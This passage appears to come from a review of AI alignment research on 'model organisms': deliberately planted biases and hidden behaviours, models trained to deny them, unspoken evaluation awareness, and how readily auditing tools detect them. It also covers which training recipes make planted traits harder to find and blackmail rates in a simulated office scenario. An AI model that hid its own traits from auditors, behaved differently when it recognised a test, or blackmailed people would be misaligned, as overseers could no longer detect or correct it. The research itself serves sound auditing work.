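The same overlap makes the rates harder to interpret. Some young patients do need aggressive treatment, so even an unbiased model will sometimes choose the "biased" answer. Wang and colleagues therefore measured the starting model's rates before setting a standard for each bias.

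| Bias | Starting model, trigger / control | Required behaviour rate | Highest allowed control rate | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young patient, aggressive treatment | 30% / 23% | 60% | 30% | 43 of 279 |
| Asian patient, low dose | 26% / 24% | 60% | 30% | 61 of 162 |
| Woman, rheumatoid arthritis | 4% / 2% | 75% | 5% | 59 of 162 |

The team trained 603 models with different settings and kept the 163 that met the standard. Each rate comes from 50 questions, so a measured rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and some models near the threshold may have been wrongly kept or rejected.

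DPO alone installed the biases badly, since its loss can fall even as the preferred answer becomes less likely. For the bias about Asian patients, the average behaviour rate was 17%, and 70% of responses contained no readable answer. Adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer increased the rate to 65% and reduced the share of responses without a readable answer to below 2%.

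With that term, the DPO models that passed were less damaged than the supervised ones. For the age bias, they kept 88% of the starting model's medical accuracy, compared with 74% for the supervised models, and the gaps for the other two biases were 10 and 17 points. The team suspected that DPO does better because its loss includes a comparison with the starting model. But the scores for supervised fine-tuning hardly changed when the team added a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the reason for DPO's advantage is still unknown.

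Wang and colleagues also advise against mixing general chat data into the training without a specific reason. In all six comparisons, the chat data made the models' reasoning easier to tell from the starting model's, because the models picked up its style. In one test, 11.1% of a model's maths solutions contained bullet points, compared with 1.5% of the starting model's. But the chat data also improved medical accuracy in four of the six comparisons, and the average of all the scores barely changed for models trained with DPO. Whether to follow the advice therefore depends on how much the style of a model's reasoning matters to the builder.

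An AI agent then audited the 163 models. It had the most success with the race bias and the least with the age bias, which matches how often the models mentioned each bias in their reasoning. When they gave the biased answer, they cited race in 79% of cases, sex in 44% and youth in 9%.

The paper concludes that the damage scores predict how well an audit will go, but its evidence is thin. Among models with the race bias, those with better medical accuracy revealed more about the bias, while among models with the gender bias, those with better chat quality revealed less. Of the 60 correlations the paper reports between a score and the agent's success, only one is still significant after the paper's correction for multiple tests. The scores correlate somewhat more strongly with the tools' raw output. A builder can therefore use the scores to reject a broken model, but not to adjust an audit's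 results for the damage.

### Merging back towards the starting model

A builder with a damaged organism can try to undo part of the training. Write W₀ for the parameters of the starting model and Wₜ for those of the model trained to show the target behaviour. The merged model has the parameters

W = (1 − q) W₀ + q Wₜ

where q is a number from 0 to 1. With q = 1 it is the trained model, and with q = 0 it is the starting model. If the training used a LoRA adapter, then Wₜ = W₀ + BA, and the formula becomes W = W₀ + qBA. The builder only has to turn down the strength of the adapter, with no further training.

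Merging is useful if damage shrinks faster than the behaviour does. To see how this can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting model's logit for the correct answer is 2 higher than for the biased one, and that the full adapter shifts the difference by 6 towards the biased answer. If the shift is proportional to q, the biased answer leads by 6q − 2. Its probability is 98% at q = 1, 94% at q = 0.8 and 73% at q = 0.5, but only 38% at q = 0.25. A builder could therefore remove a fifth of the change (q = 0.8) and barely weaken the behaviour. A real network is not linear in its parameters, so the right value of q has to be found by experiment.

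In one model with the age bias, the behaviour rate was 72% before merging and still above 70% at q = 0.8. At q = 0.6 and below, the rate no longer met the standard. As q fell across the tested range, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the starting model's, and the score for naturalness of reasoning rose from 0.91 to 1.

Merging therefore keeps a model closer to the starting model but weakens the behaviour. Wang and colleagues report that merged models had the best average scores for all three biases, but the improvement over plain DPO was only about one point for the age bias and less for the others. Merged models were also much less likely to keep the behaviour, with only 58 of 315 meeting the standard, compared with 34 of 72 unmerged DPO models. For a builder who needs a strong behaviour, the small gain may not be worth the work of finding a merged model that meets the standard.

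### Are existing organisms "fried"?

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, raised the same worry a few months earlier. The research group tested AuditBench models, models with emergent misalignment, and models trained to play characters such as a poet. It compared each with its starting model on general knowledge, instruction-following, unnecessary refusals, and perplexity on web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a higher value means worse prediction. The group also scored the coherence of each model's preferences from 0 to 1.

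Almost every organism lost a good deal of preference coherence. Most did well on MMLU, but many followed instructions less reliably and predicted web text less accurately, and none came close to its starting model's performance on every test.

One AuditBench model was built on a version of Qwen that reasons before answering, and was trained to defer to users. It used its thinking blocks correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the starting model. In some responses it filled the block with junk, and in others it left out the tags that mark the block.

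The other problem was that models brought up their training documents unprompted. The group ran the document-trained Qwen models without the system prompt that identifies them as PRISM-4, the assistant in those documents. Even so, 15.2% of 18,584 completions mentioned PRISM-4 or its invented maker, Nexus. For example, when asked what had inspired an author to write a book, the flattery model credited PRISM-4 and its habit of giving personal praise. In a sample of 300 such completions, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also stated the planted behaviour as a fact. By these figures, about 3% of all completions disclosed the behaviour unprompted, so an auditor who read a hundred completions would probably see it.

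Commenters on the post disputed how much of this was damage. One of AuditBench's developers said the team had deliberately trained the models without reasoning, in a conversation format with no thinking tags, which probably accounts for the broken blocks. The team had also hardly used the Qwen models, and all its core results came from Llama. Another commenter had seen Qwen3-32B completely lose its ability to reason after full fine-tuning on answers without reasoning, while training with LoRA sometimes left the model normal. The fall from 100% to 56% is therefore a real effect of one particular training choice, and is weak evidence about model organisms in general.

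In a further reply, a commenter called most of the remaining evidence "quite weak". It is unclear whether high perplexity on web text is bad in a chat model, which isn't supposed to write like a web page. MMLU scores fell noticeably only in models with personas such as the poet, which might not be expected to answer exam questions plainly. Training a model to be humorous should make it follow precise instructions less well, and training one to be extremely good should make it refuse more. The commenter thought the loss of preference coherence might point to something real. They also thought the planted behaviours were too conspicuous for a hard test of auditing, which is a separate criticism from saying the models are broken.

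The evidence about leaked training data stands up best to these objections. It doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a benchmark, and the leak directly affects what an audit measures, since a real model with a hidden flaw would not have been trained on thousands of documents describing it. Another commenter, from a small independent team, reported finding similar leaks in many public model organisms outside AuditBench. The team's method samples many completions from a model and ranks them by how much more probable they are under that model than under a trusted reference model. Completions that reveal the planted behaviour often rank in the top ten.

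### When the property is an internal state

Some properties, unlike a bias about doses, are internal states that may not show in the model's answers. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a model to study one such state, in which a model recognises that a prompt is a test but doesn't say so. This matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

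Developers usually measure a model's awareness of being evaluated by counting how often it mentions this in its reasoning, but that count can be misleading. According to figures that Donnelly and colleagues quote, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the UK AI Security Institute asked the models after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. Asking doesn't solve the problem, because the question may prompt a thought that the model didn't have during the interaction.

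Donnelly and colleagues wanted a visible sign, on each prompt, of whether the model believed that someone was evaluating it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing an invented company's X100 models, which add the symbol § to an answer whenever they hold this belief. Further training removed most talk of evaluation from the model's reasoning.

The model added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU and 14.8% of its answers to questions from real users when the system prompt identified it as an X100 model. These behaviour and control rates are consistent with success, but a model that had only learned to mark multiple-choice questions could produce similar rates. Nobody can check directly whether the model recognised a given prompt as a test, so the team needed evidence beyond behaviour.

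The paper first compared the symbol with the starting model's written reasoning about the same 3,176 prompts. The symbol appeared on 72.4% of the prompts that the starting model had described as test-like and on 16.5% of the others. But it appeared on only 10.6% of prompts where the starting model had suspected that the user was trying to evaluate it, compared with 23.7% of the rest. The symbol therefore goes with recognition of test-like questions rather than suspicion about the user's motives, which is a narrower property than the paper's title suggests. The higher rate on test-like prompts may also come mostly from differences between question sets. On MMLU, the symbol appeared almost every time, although the starting model mentioned a test in only about a third of cases.

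The team then kept the questions the same and changed the system prompt, which may have changed what the model believed. It also calculated the average difference between the starting model's activations on sentences such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and its activations on sentences about real users, then added this difference to the new model's activations or subtracted it. The table shows the percentage of answers with the symbol.

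| Questions | X100 prompt only | Told it is under evaluation | Told it is not | Activations pushed towards evaluation | Activations pushed towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 90.6 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
| Real users (WildChat) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 0.9 |
| Simulated office tasks | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | not tested | not tested |

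The fall from 99.7% to 0.1% rules out the possibility that the model was only detecting multiple-choice questions, since one sentence in the system prompt would not stop such a detector from marking them. The rise on harmful requests is weaker evidence, because some of the training examples had included the statement that the model was under evaluation. The activation results suggest that the symbol depends partly on a representation of evaluation that existed before the training, because the direction comes from the starting model, which had never learned what the symbol means. However, the effect on MMLU was small.

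The model almost never added the symbol in the office tasks, even when told that it was under evaluation, so a missing symbol doesn't mean that the model failed to recognise a test. Donnelly and colleagues attribute the symbol's absence to the format of these tasks, which is very different from that of the training data.

They also had to show that the awareness was unspoken. A judge read the model's reasoning, and one of the researchers checked the judge on 50 examples and agreed with it on 47. Those examples came from the starting model, so the check doesn't directly cover the trained model's reasoning. The judge found that 621 of the 714 responses with the symbol did not mention a test question. On TruthfulQA, the model still mentioned one in 20% of its reasoning.

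Finally, the team checked for damage. Accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88.4% on MMLU and from 85.9% to 81.6% on TruthfulQA, and the model followed instructions somewhat less well. Its responses also became much shorter, with the typical length on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, falling from 2,445 tokens to 486. Donnelly and colleagues do not consider this a serious problem, but a judge using Wang and colleagues' test could probably tell the two models apart by length alone. Shorter reasoning also leaves less room to mention a test, which may partly explain the model's silence about being tested.

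The team used the symbol as the answer key and tried to predict it from the model's activations before it appeared. They tested linear probes, a relative of the logit lens called the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The best version of each had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the higher scores may be uninformative, because on BBH the prompt's first word, "Answer" or "Make", predicts the symbol with a score of 0.97. A tool could therefore do well there without detecting any awareness.

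The label may also explain some of the low scores. All three kinds of tool scored close to chance on a set of prompts with hints of a test environment. The starting model had suspected an evaluation in 27% of its reasoning on these prompts, but the trained model added the symbol to only 4.8% of its answers. If the trained model still had that suspicion, a tool that correctly detected it would usually have counted as wrong.

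## Traces of narrow training and the effect of the recipe

A model organism can pass every behavioural test and still be unrealistically easy to audit, because training on a single topic also changes how a model processes text on other topics. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) showed this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They gave trained models the first few words of random web pages, and the activations often revealed what the training had been about. Wang and colleagues use the same idea in their score for the naturalness of activations.

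### Subtracting the starting model

Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 web passages through both the starting model and the trained model. They recorded the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens, and for each position they calculated

δ = average of (h_trained − h_start)

where h is the activation at that position. The difference for a single passage depends partly on what the passage says. If those passage-specific parts are independent, averaging over 10,000 passages shrinks them to about a hundredth of their size. What remains is the change that training makes to any text, including text about football or tax.

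The team put δ into words with a technique called Patchscope. They wrote a prompt that repeats words in a pattern, such as "dog → dog, house → house, ?", and inserted a scaled copy of δ at the end. The model continues the pattern with a word for whatever δ represents. The team also steered the trained model by adding a scaled copy of δ to its activations at every token while it answered 20 everyday prompts. They used the highest strength that still gave coherent text.

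One of these prompts asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. With steering, a model trained on false cake facts wrote about a cake-baking method, and a model trained on risky financial advice recommended growth stocks. A third model, which had acquired a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers, wrote about "cat coffee". Patchscope gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for that model. The trace can therefore show what a model learned even when a reader would find no sign of it in the training data.

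The study covered 33 model organisms built on seven starting models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six showed emergent misalignment, six gave hints about a secret word, and one expressed a love of cats. On average, between 20% and 80% of the 20 most likely Patchscope words were relevant to the training, depending on the type of organism and the starting model.

### What an agent could work out

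Minder and colleagues tested whether these clues were enough to identify the training by giving them to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both the trained model and the starting model. Other agents received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts instead of the clues. A judge with access to the correct answer graded each agent's description of the training from 1 to 5.

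| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

To earn a grade of 2 on a false-fact model, the agent only had to name the core topic, such as advice on baking cakes. Higher grades required particular facts, such as the 450°F oven. The difference therefore reveals the topic of a model's training much better than it reveals what the model will say. Knowing the topic still helps an auditor, who can then ask the model about it. The secret-word models were an exception to the general pattern, because they openly described their guessing game and agents did very well on them by chatting alone.

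An auditor doesn't need the exact starting model for this. In another test, on ten false-fact models, the team subtracted the activations of the pretrained model that the chat model was made from. The difference then included everything the developer's post-training had changed, as well as the planted fact. The trace was fainter, but the agent did about as well as before. By contrast, the team found little or no readable trace from ordinary chat training with no planted behaviour. Models that others had adapted to a professional domain showed intermediate traces.

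### Why the trace forms

If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss a little by always expecting cakes. Nothing in the data penalises this shortcut, because no document is about anything else. Minder and colleagues therefore suspected that the trace is a form of overfitting, and tested this by removing it. They replaced the trained model's activation h_trained with

h′ = h_trained + δ [ δ · (h_start − h_trained) ] / ‖δ‖²

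The bracket measures how far the two models differ along δ, so h′ matches the starting model along δ and the trained model in every other direction.

If the trace is overfitting, removing it should make the model worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting ordinary web text. This happened with the Qwen and Llama models. With Gemma, removing the trace worsened prediction of the training documents but did not improve prediction of web text. The team's explanation is that training had changed Gemma's activations so much that replacing them in almost any direction did some harm. In support of this, swapping directions taken from pairs of random tokens had almost no effect on the other two models but raised Gemma's loss.

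The team then added general web pages to 40,000 documents about a false fact. One web page for every ten documents already weakened the trace considerably. At one page per document, no agent averaged a grade above 2. But the web pages also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model whose trace had vanished at the lowest ratio. Using fewer documents had the same drawback. Minder and colleagues advise builders to mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the target property.

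### Finding the same content in the outputs

An auditor can look for similar traces without reading activations. The small independent team that found leaked training data in many public organisms did this when it ranked completions by the gap between two perplexities. On the scale of log-probabilities, the gap for a completion of n tokens is

gap = (1/n) Σ [ log p(yₜ) − log p₀(yₜ) ]

where p is the trained model and p₀ is a trusted reference model. If a completion has a perplexity of 4 under the trained model and 12 under the reference, the gap is log 3, or about 1.1. A bland sentence about the weather has a gap near zero, because both models predict it equally well.

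The ranking can only find behaviour that appears in the sampled completions, and a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 completions probably won't. Minder and colleagues mention a related approach by Aranguri and McGrath, who amplify the difference between two models' logits to bring out rare behaviour. In a simple version, each token's logit u becomes u + α(u − u₀), where u₀ is its logit in the reference model. Suppose training has raised a word's probability from 0.1% to 1%. With α = 1, amplification multiplies the word's weight by ten again, which raises its probability to about 9%. Like the activation differences, both the ranking and logit amplification need a reference model.

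### How narrow fine-tuning differs from ordinary training

A readable trace is one symptom of a wider problem with narrow training. Ordinary training uses a broad mixture of text and tasks, so the loss constrains most of what the model does. When all the data concerns one topic, the loss does not constrain behaviour elsewhere, which can change in odd ways. Emergent misalignment may be partly a result of this, since training data made up of insecure code contains no examples of how to answer a bored user or a question about marriage.

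Narrow data can also make a topic too prominent in the model's representations, as when models bring up implanted facts unprompted. This matters in studies unrelated to auditing too. If researchers implant facts about a model's own training to see how it reacts, they also make those facts especially prominent, whereas a realistically trained model might draw on other facts that favour the opposite response.

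The learned behaviour may also be more fragile, surviving fewer changes of context and carrying over to fewer related tasks. Other possible causes of unrealistic results include the order of the data, the use of an adapter, and the optimiser's internal state when fine-tuning begins.

Narrow fine-tuning still has uses. Where researchers understand a mechanism well, they can predict whether it will survive a change of training method. For instance, the theory of subliminal learning implies that the effect should occur under certain conditions regardless of the rest of the training. Narrow training also happens in practice, since OpenAI's customers can fine-tune its models on data they choose and use the resulting models. And a future misaligned model might share some properties of narrowly trained models. A model that schemes could carry traces of scheming in its activations even while it does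 something harmless.

All training after pretraining is narrow to some degree, since deployed models have fixations and blind spots too. But the faint traces that Minder and colleagues found after chat training suggest that the degree of narrowness matters. The most direct way to test whether a result depends on narrow data is to put the same examples into a broader training mixture and see whether the result holds.

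### One behaviour, seven recipes

Szablewski and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale. Besides the models with false cake facts, they built models with a preference for Italian food, which should appear when a conversation turns to food, and models that bring up submarines in any discussion of military matters. For each property they used seven recipes:

- Preference pairs blended into the original post-training of OLMo 2, so that they made up less than 2.5% of that stage.
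- Preference pairs applied to the finished chat model, alone or with an equal amount of unrelated data.
- Demonstrations, again alone or with an equal amount of unrelated data.
- Synthetic documents, again alone or with an equal amount of unrelated data.

Applying every recipe to two small starting models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, gives 42 models. Fourteen repeats of the OLMo cake models with reshuffled data and five submarine models trained on data from a different source bring the total to 61.

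The team matched the models' behaviour rates for Italian food and submarines, as it had for the cake facts, so that stronger behaviour would not make some models easier to read. For OLMo, the rates were 23% to 31% for the cake facts, 9% to 15% for Italian food and 73% to 81% for submarines. The untrained OLMo already mentioned submarines in 21% of its answers, so training raised that rate by less than the range suggests. Control rates averaged 0.14%.

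Models with equal rates can still behave differently. One cake model could repeatedly recommend the hot oven while another spreads the same number of errors over all eight facts. The team also had a language model try to guess each property from ordinary answers to unrelated prompts. It nearly always failed, except with the OLMo submarine models trained on documents. The main comparisons leave out the document-trained submarine models for both starting models.

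### Same behaviour, different readability

The main test used activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. Szablewski and colleagues collected activation differences on 20 prompts unrelated to any of the properties, had an oracle describe the differences, and gave the descriptions to a language model that had not been told the organism's property. This model made 240 guesses for each organism, and judges decided whether each guess was right. The reported accuracy is for whichever of two layers worked better.

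Accuracy averaged 41.1% across the trained models but 10.8% for those trained on the blended preference data. Steering also revealed very little about the blended models. This recipe, the most realistic of the seven, therefore tended to produce the models hardest to interpret, although their behaviour was about as strong as that of the others.

The logit lens results were less orderly. The next table shows the average probability the lens placed on words relevant to the planted property when the team applied it to the OLMo models' activation differences. Each figure is for the best of three layers.

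| Recipe | Cakes | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended preference pairs | 0.20% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| Preference pairs alone | 0.07% | 0.9% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 0.01% | 0.1% | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations alone | 0.04% | 0.1% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.1% | left out |
| Documents alone | 2.4% | 0.04% | left out |

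To estimate how high a model could score by chance, the team had each property's judge grade models with other properties. Many of the small values do not exceed that level, so differences among them mean little. Other differences are large. Demonstrations alone made the submarine models by far the easiest to read, but left almost nothing visible in the cake models, where documents worked best.

Changing the starting model or the source of the data sometimes changed the ranking of the recipes too. The team rebuilt five submarine models on pairs that a language model had written from scratch, instead of existing pairs with submarines added to the preferred answer. The new models mentioned submarines at broadly similar rates but were consistently harder to read, by margins that varied between recipes.

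The order of the data had little effect. Szablewski and colleagues trained each of the seven OLMo cake models three times, with the examples in a different order each time, and each model's three scores were usually close. This suggests that the differences between recipes are not just due to chance in training. But most tools scored near zero on the cake models whatever the order, which left little room for the scores to vary. Repeating the experiment with the submarine models would have been a stronger test.

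Most of these successes depended on having the starting model for comparison. When the team applied the logit lens to a trained model's activations without subtracting the starting model's, relevant words almost disappeared. The submarine model's figure fell from the 68.7% in the table to about 0.001%. Sparse autoencoders did badly even with the subtraction. The team tried them on 12 Gemma models with unrelated prompts, and only one model scored above chance.

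### Students that are harder to read than their teachers

The team then used its models as teachers. Each teacher answered a set of prompts, and the team trained fresh models on the answers as demonstrations. To avoid subliminal learning, OLMo teachers were paired with Gemma students and vice versa. There were 24 teachers for each starting model, including some that had only received an instruction in the prompt. Each teacher had two students, trained on different data mixtures, for a total of 96 students.

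Szablewski and colleagues matched each student's behaviour rate to its teacher's. Even so, oracle accuracy averaged only 16.3% for the students of trained teachers.

| Models | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained models, all recipes | 41.1% |
| Trained models with blended preference pairs | 10.8% |
| Students of teachers trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
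| Students of teachers trained on ordinary preference pairs | 6.0% |
| Students of teachers trained on blended preference pairs | 4.8% |

A builder can make a hard test with little compute by training a teacher on ordinary preference pairs and then a student on the teacher's answers. The student is at least as hard to read as a model made by blending data into OLMo's post-training, and the builder doesn't need a developer's original training data. Blending took four H100 processors about four hours per model, while ordinary fine-tuning took a single A100 about half an hour.

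The team suggests that ordinary organisms are easy to read partly because their training data is written in an unnatural style. A student learns from its teacher's normal answers, so it never sees that style. This would account for most of the table, but it does not fit well with the students whose teachers had only an instruction in the prompt. Oracles read these students more easily than the others, even though their training data was also ordinary model output. The team warns that this group is hard to compare with the rest, because some of its members showed the behaviour more often on unrelated prompts or revealed it in plain conversation. The reason students are hard to read will remain uncertain until someone removes these differences.

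### Does unrelated data hide the trace?

The two studies found different effects from mixing in unrelated data. Minder and colleagues found that it reliably weakened the trace, even at one web page for every ten documents. Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of planted and unrelated data, which should have weakened the trace much more. But in their eight comparisons with OLMo models, mixing clearly lowered oracle accuracy in two, clearly raised it in two and made little difference in four. Among the students, mixing lowered accuracy by 17.4 points on average if the teacher had learned from demonstrations, but raised it by 9.8 points if the teacher had learned from documents.

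A likely reason is that the studies held different things constant. Minder and colleagues kept the number of planted documents at 40,000 and let the behaviour weaken, whereas Szablewski and colleagues varied the amount of training to keep the behaviour rate constant. To reach the same rate with preference pairs about cakes, OLMo needed 2,688 planted pairs when trained on them alone but about 6,750 when they were mixed with unrelated data. For Gemma, the number rose from 384 to about 6,140. In these cases, the model trained on the mixture had seen many more examples of the behaviour, which could restore a trace that the unrelated data had weakened.

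A weaker behaviour cannot fully explain the effect of mixing, because in Minder and colleagues' Qwen and Gemma models the trace faded much more than the false facts did. The OLMo cake models trained on documents also needed fewer planted examples in the mixture, about 720 compared with 960.

The studies also mixed in different data. Minder and colleagues tested only documents and added web pages to them. Szablewski and colleagues did the same for their documents but added ordinary preference data to their pairs and demonstrations, and later found that about 36% of that dataset consisted of duplicates. Repeated answers give a model less of the variety that mixing is supposed to provide. Some of the four unchanged results may also have come from models that were already so hard to read that mixing could not lower the score much further.

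The logit lens results in the second study moderately support the first. In the submarine models, mixing reduced the probability on relevant words from 68.7% to 16.2% for demonstrations and from 20.8% to 9.5% for preference pairs. Mixing therefore seems to weaken the trace in many cases, but a builder who trains longer to recover the behaviour may lose the benefit. Settling the question would require increasing the share of unrelated data step by step while keeping the behaviour rate constant, and applying both teams' tools to the same models. For now, a builder who mixes in other data should still measure the trace afterwards.

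### When a score belongs to the recipe

Suppose two teams test the logit lens on models that bring up submarines. The first trains its model only on demonstrations, finds 68.7% of the probability on relevant words and concludes that the tool works very well. The second mixes preference pairs into post-training, finds 3.4% and concludes that the tool hardly works. Yet the second model mentions submarines slightly more often, in 80.5% of its answers compared with 75.2% for the first. Both teams used the tool correctly, but their results depend on how they built their models.

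A training recipe can make a tool look better than it is if all the training text is about one topic. The tool then only has to detect a constant shift towards that topic, such as cakes, which is much easier than finding out when and why a model gives bad advice. We can't infer from success on such a model how well the tool would work if the behaviour were active only when relevant.

A recipe can also make a tool look worse than it is. Testing the logit lens only on cake models trained with demonstrations would reveal almost nothing, although training on documents installs the same false facts at a similar rate and leaves a visible trace. Damage to the model may have a similar effect, since Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens tended to do better when retraining had improved the model's general ability. The choice of layer also matters. Minder and colleagues read the middle layer,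 but the logit lens usually worked better near the end of the network in Szablewski and colleagues' models.

The choice of recipe can affect comparisons between tools as well as a single tool's scores, because if the ranking of recipes differs from one tool to the next, the recipe can determine which tool wins a benchmark. Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend that benchmarks include several recipes and starting models, match the models' behaviour rates, and add student models whose teachers were trained on preference pairs. Their own models have only about a billion parameters and harmless habits, so the size of these effects in a large model with a dangerous habit is unknown.

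The recipe with the lowest scores is not necessarily the most realistic. Blended models are arguably realistic whatever their scores, because their planted data passed through a real post-training stage along with all the other data. That reason does not apply to students of fine-tuned teachers. A tool can fail on these students even though their behaviour is easy to observe, but a natural case might be easier or harder for the tool to read.

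### Training before or after the chat model exists

Six of the seven recipes start from a finished chat model, whereas a model that picks up a property in pretraining has it before becoming an assistant. Builders can test whether this order matters by grafting, which means training an adapter on the pretrained model and adding it to the chat model. Nutter and colleagues ran such a test on OLMo 3 32B, whose developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training. They trained adapters for excessive concern for animal welfare at several stages and attached each one to the later checkpoints.

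They measured two kinds of damage. The first was reality drift, measured as the gap between the probability of "real" for real people and things and for made-up ones. The second was a change in how decided the model's preferences were. They had the model choose between pairs of items from a list of 500 and estimated the probability P of each choice. The score is the average of |2P − 1|, multiplied by 100, so a model that picks each item in a pair half the time scores 0, and one that always picks the same item scores 100. The table gives the results for the final chat model.

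| When the adapter was trained | Behaviour score | Decided preferences | Real minus made-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | not applicable | 61.3 | 72.1 |
| Before any post-training | 42.4 | 63.4 | 69.5 |
| At one of three later stages | 57.0 for the last stage | 31.9–44.2 | 41.8–48.7 |

Only the adapter trained before post-training left the model's preferences and sense of reality nearly intact. Moving an adapter from one post-training checkpoint to another did not help preserve them, so the benefit came from training the adapter before the model became an assistant.

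However, the behaviour was also weaker, and a weaker intervention should do less damage. Nutter and colleagues addressed this with a separate set of false facts in Qwen3-14B. They stopped the ordinary document training as soon as the model believed the facts about as strongly as the grafted model did. At that point the ordinary model scored 33.1 for decided preferences and the grafted one 60.1, compared with 65.3 before any training. Weaker behaviour therefore does not fully explain the advantage of grafting, at least for these facts.

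Grafting only approximates training in the natural order. To see how close it comes, the team trained the pretrained Qwen3-14B on a mixture of animal-welfare documents and web text, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. This model's belief in made-up things was only slightly higher than that of a comparison model trained without the documents. Grafting avoided about a third of the extra belief that ordinary document training caused. On school maths problems, the model with ordinary document training fell to 3%, while the grafted model scored 65% and the model trained in the natural order scored 92%.

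The strength of the behaviour also differed. The model trained in the natural order scored 46 for concern about animals, compared with 29 for the comparison model, while the grafted and ordinary versions scored 72 and 66. Post-training had apparently removed much of what the model had learned from the documents. A graft avoids this loss because builders add it after post-training.

A larger case involved a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that another group had trained on documents about the principles an AI should follow. Before post-training, this training almost eliminated blackmail in a simulated office scenario. By the end of post-training, the model blackmailed in 32.5% of runs, compared with 45% for a comparison model trained without the documents. When Nutter and colleagues grafted the effect of the documents onto the finished comparison model, the rate was 0.2%. A developer who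 relied on the graft would have correctly predicted that the documents would reduce blackmail, but would have greatly overestimated how much of the reduction would survive post-training.

The format of the data also matters. When the team trained an adapter for the pretrained Qwen3-14B on conversations with bad medical advice and then applied it to the chat model, the chat model gave misaligned answers only 0.13% of the time, compared with 15.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Tripling the adapter's strength raised the rate to 15.8%, and most answers were still coherent. An auditor who tested the adapter only at normal strength would have missed the effect.

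Szablewski and colleagues expect that the earlier a model acquires a property, the harder it will be to detect, because later training spreads the property and entangles it with everything else. Their results with blended models are consistent with this but involve only one late stage of training. The grafting results concern beliefs, preferences and abilities, so they don't show whether a grafted property is also harder to detect. It may not be, because adding an adapter at the end skips the later training that is supposed to entangle the property. Comparing activation differences in grafted models, ordinary organisms and models trained in the natural order would test the idea directly.

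## From a built model to ordinary models

Researchers usually build a model organism to learn about other models, such as a chatbot that picked up a bias in ordinary training. Some conclusions about that chatbot require a much closer resemblance to the organism than other conclusions do.

### Four conclusions from one experiment

Suppose researchers fine-tune ten chat models on conversations about travel so that they favour one airline. The models recommend the airline, deny having a favourite when asked, and also tend to recommend the airline's credit card. A white-box tool identifies the preference in all ten. The researchers might then draw four conclusions about a commercial chatbot that favours an airline for unknown reasons.

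| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A chatbot can favour an airline and deny it | The built models really do both |
| Asking the commercial chatbot will fail, because asking failed here | The commercial chatbot's preference is at least as hard to discover by asking |
| The tool will work on the commercial chatbot, because it worked here | The commercial chatbot's preference is no harder for the tool to find |
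| The commercial chatbot will also recommend the credit card | The preference itself causes those recommendations, not the way the researchers planted it |

The safest claim to draw from a built model is that a chatbot can have the property, because one genuine example establishes this. But the example doesn't show how often ordinary training produces the property, so its main use is to suggest what to look for. The philosophers LaFollette and Shanks (1995), who write about animal experiments, call models used this way hypothetical analogical models and consider them "exceedingly valuable", especially for discovery.

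Researchers need the organism to be the easier case to conclude that a method will fail elsewhere, and the harder case to conclude that it will succeed. Narrow training often leaves traces that make a planted property unusually easy to find, which strengthens the argument from failure and weakens the argument from success. The argument from failure can still be wrong if the experiment handicapped the method, as Pando's limit of ten inputs may have done, or if the builders trained their models to deny the preference more firmly than the commercial chatbot would.

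Builders can try to make an organism harder than any real case, which Ward calls a worst-case organism. But a model can be harder for one method and easier for another. The AuditBench models were given extra training not to admit their behaviour, yet some readily revealed it when continuing raw text. An organism therefore has to be harder in every respect that matters to the method. To confirm that, the builders would have to know what clues are available in the commercial chatbot.

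The conclusion about the credit card has a different weakness. The model may recommend the card because favouring an airline naturally leads to that, or because the model that wrote its training conversations often mentioned the card. In the second case, a chatbot that acquired its preference from scattered travel blogs might never mention the card.

The conclusions about the tool and the credit card are the weakest of the four because a mistake in either would leave no sign in the built models. Building a hundred models in the same way would measure the tool's success rate on such models more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the commercial chatbot is that kind of model.

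### How biologists judge a mouse with depression

Biologists face the same problem when they draw conclusions about patients from animals with a counterpart of an illness. Many of them judge such animals by three criteria that the psychologist Paul Willner proposed in the 1980s for models of depression. *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* defines them roughly as follows:

- Face validity means that the animal's behaviour resembles the patients' main symptoms.
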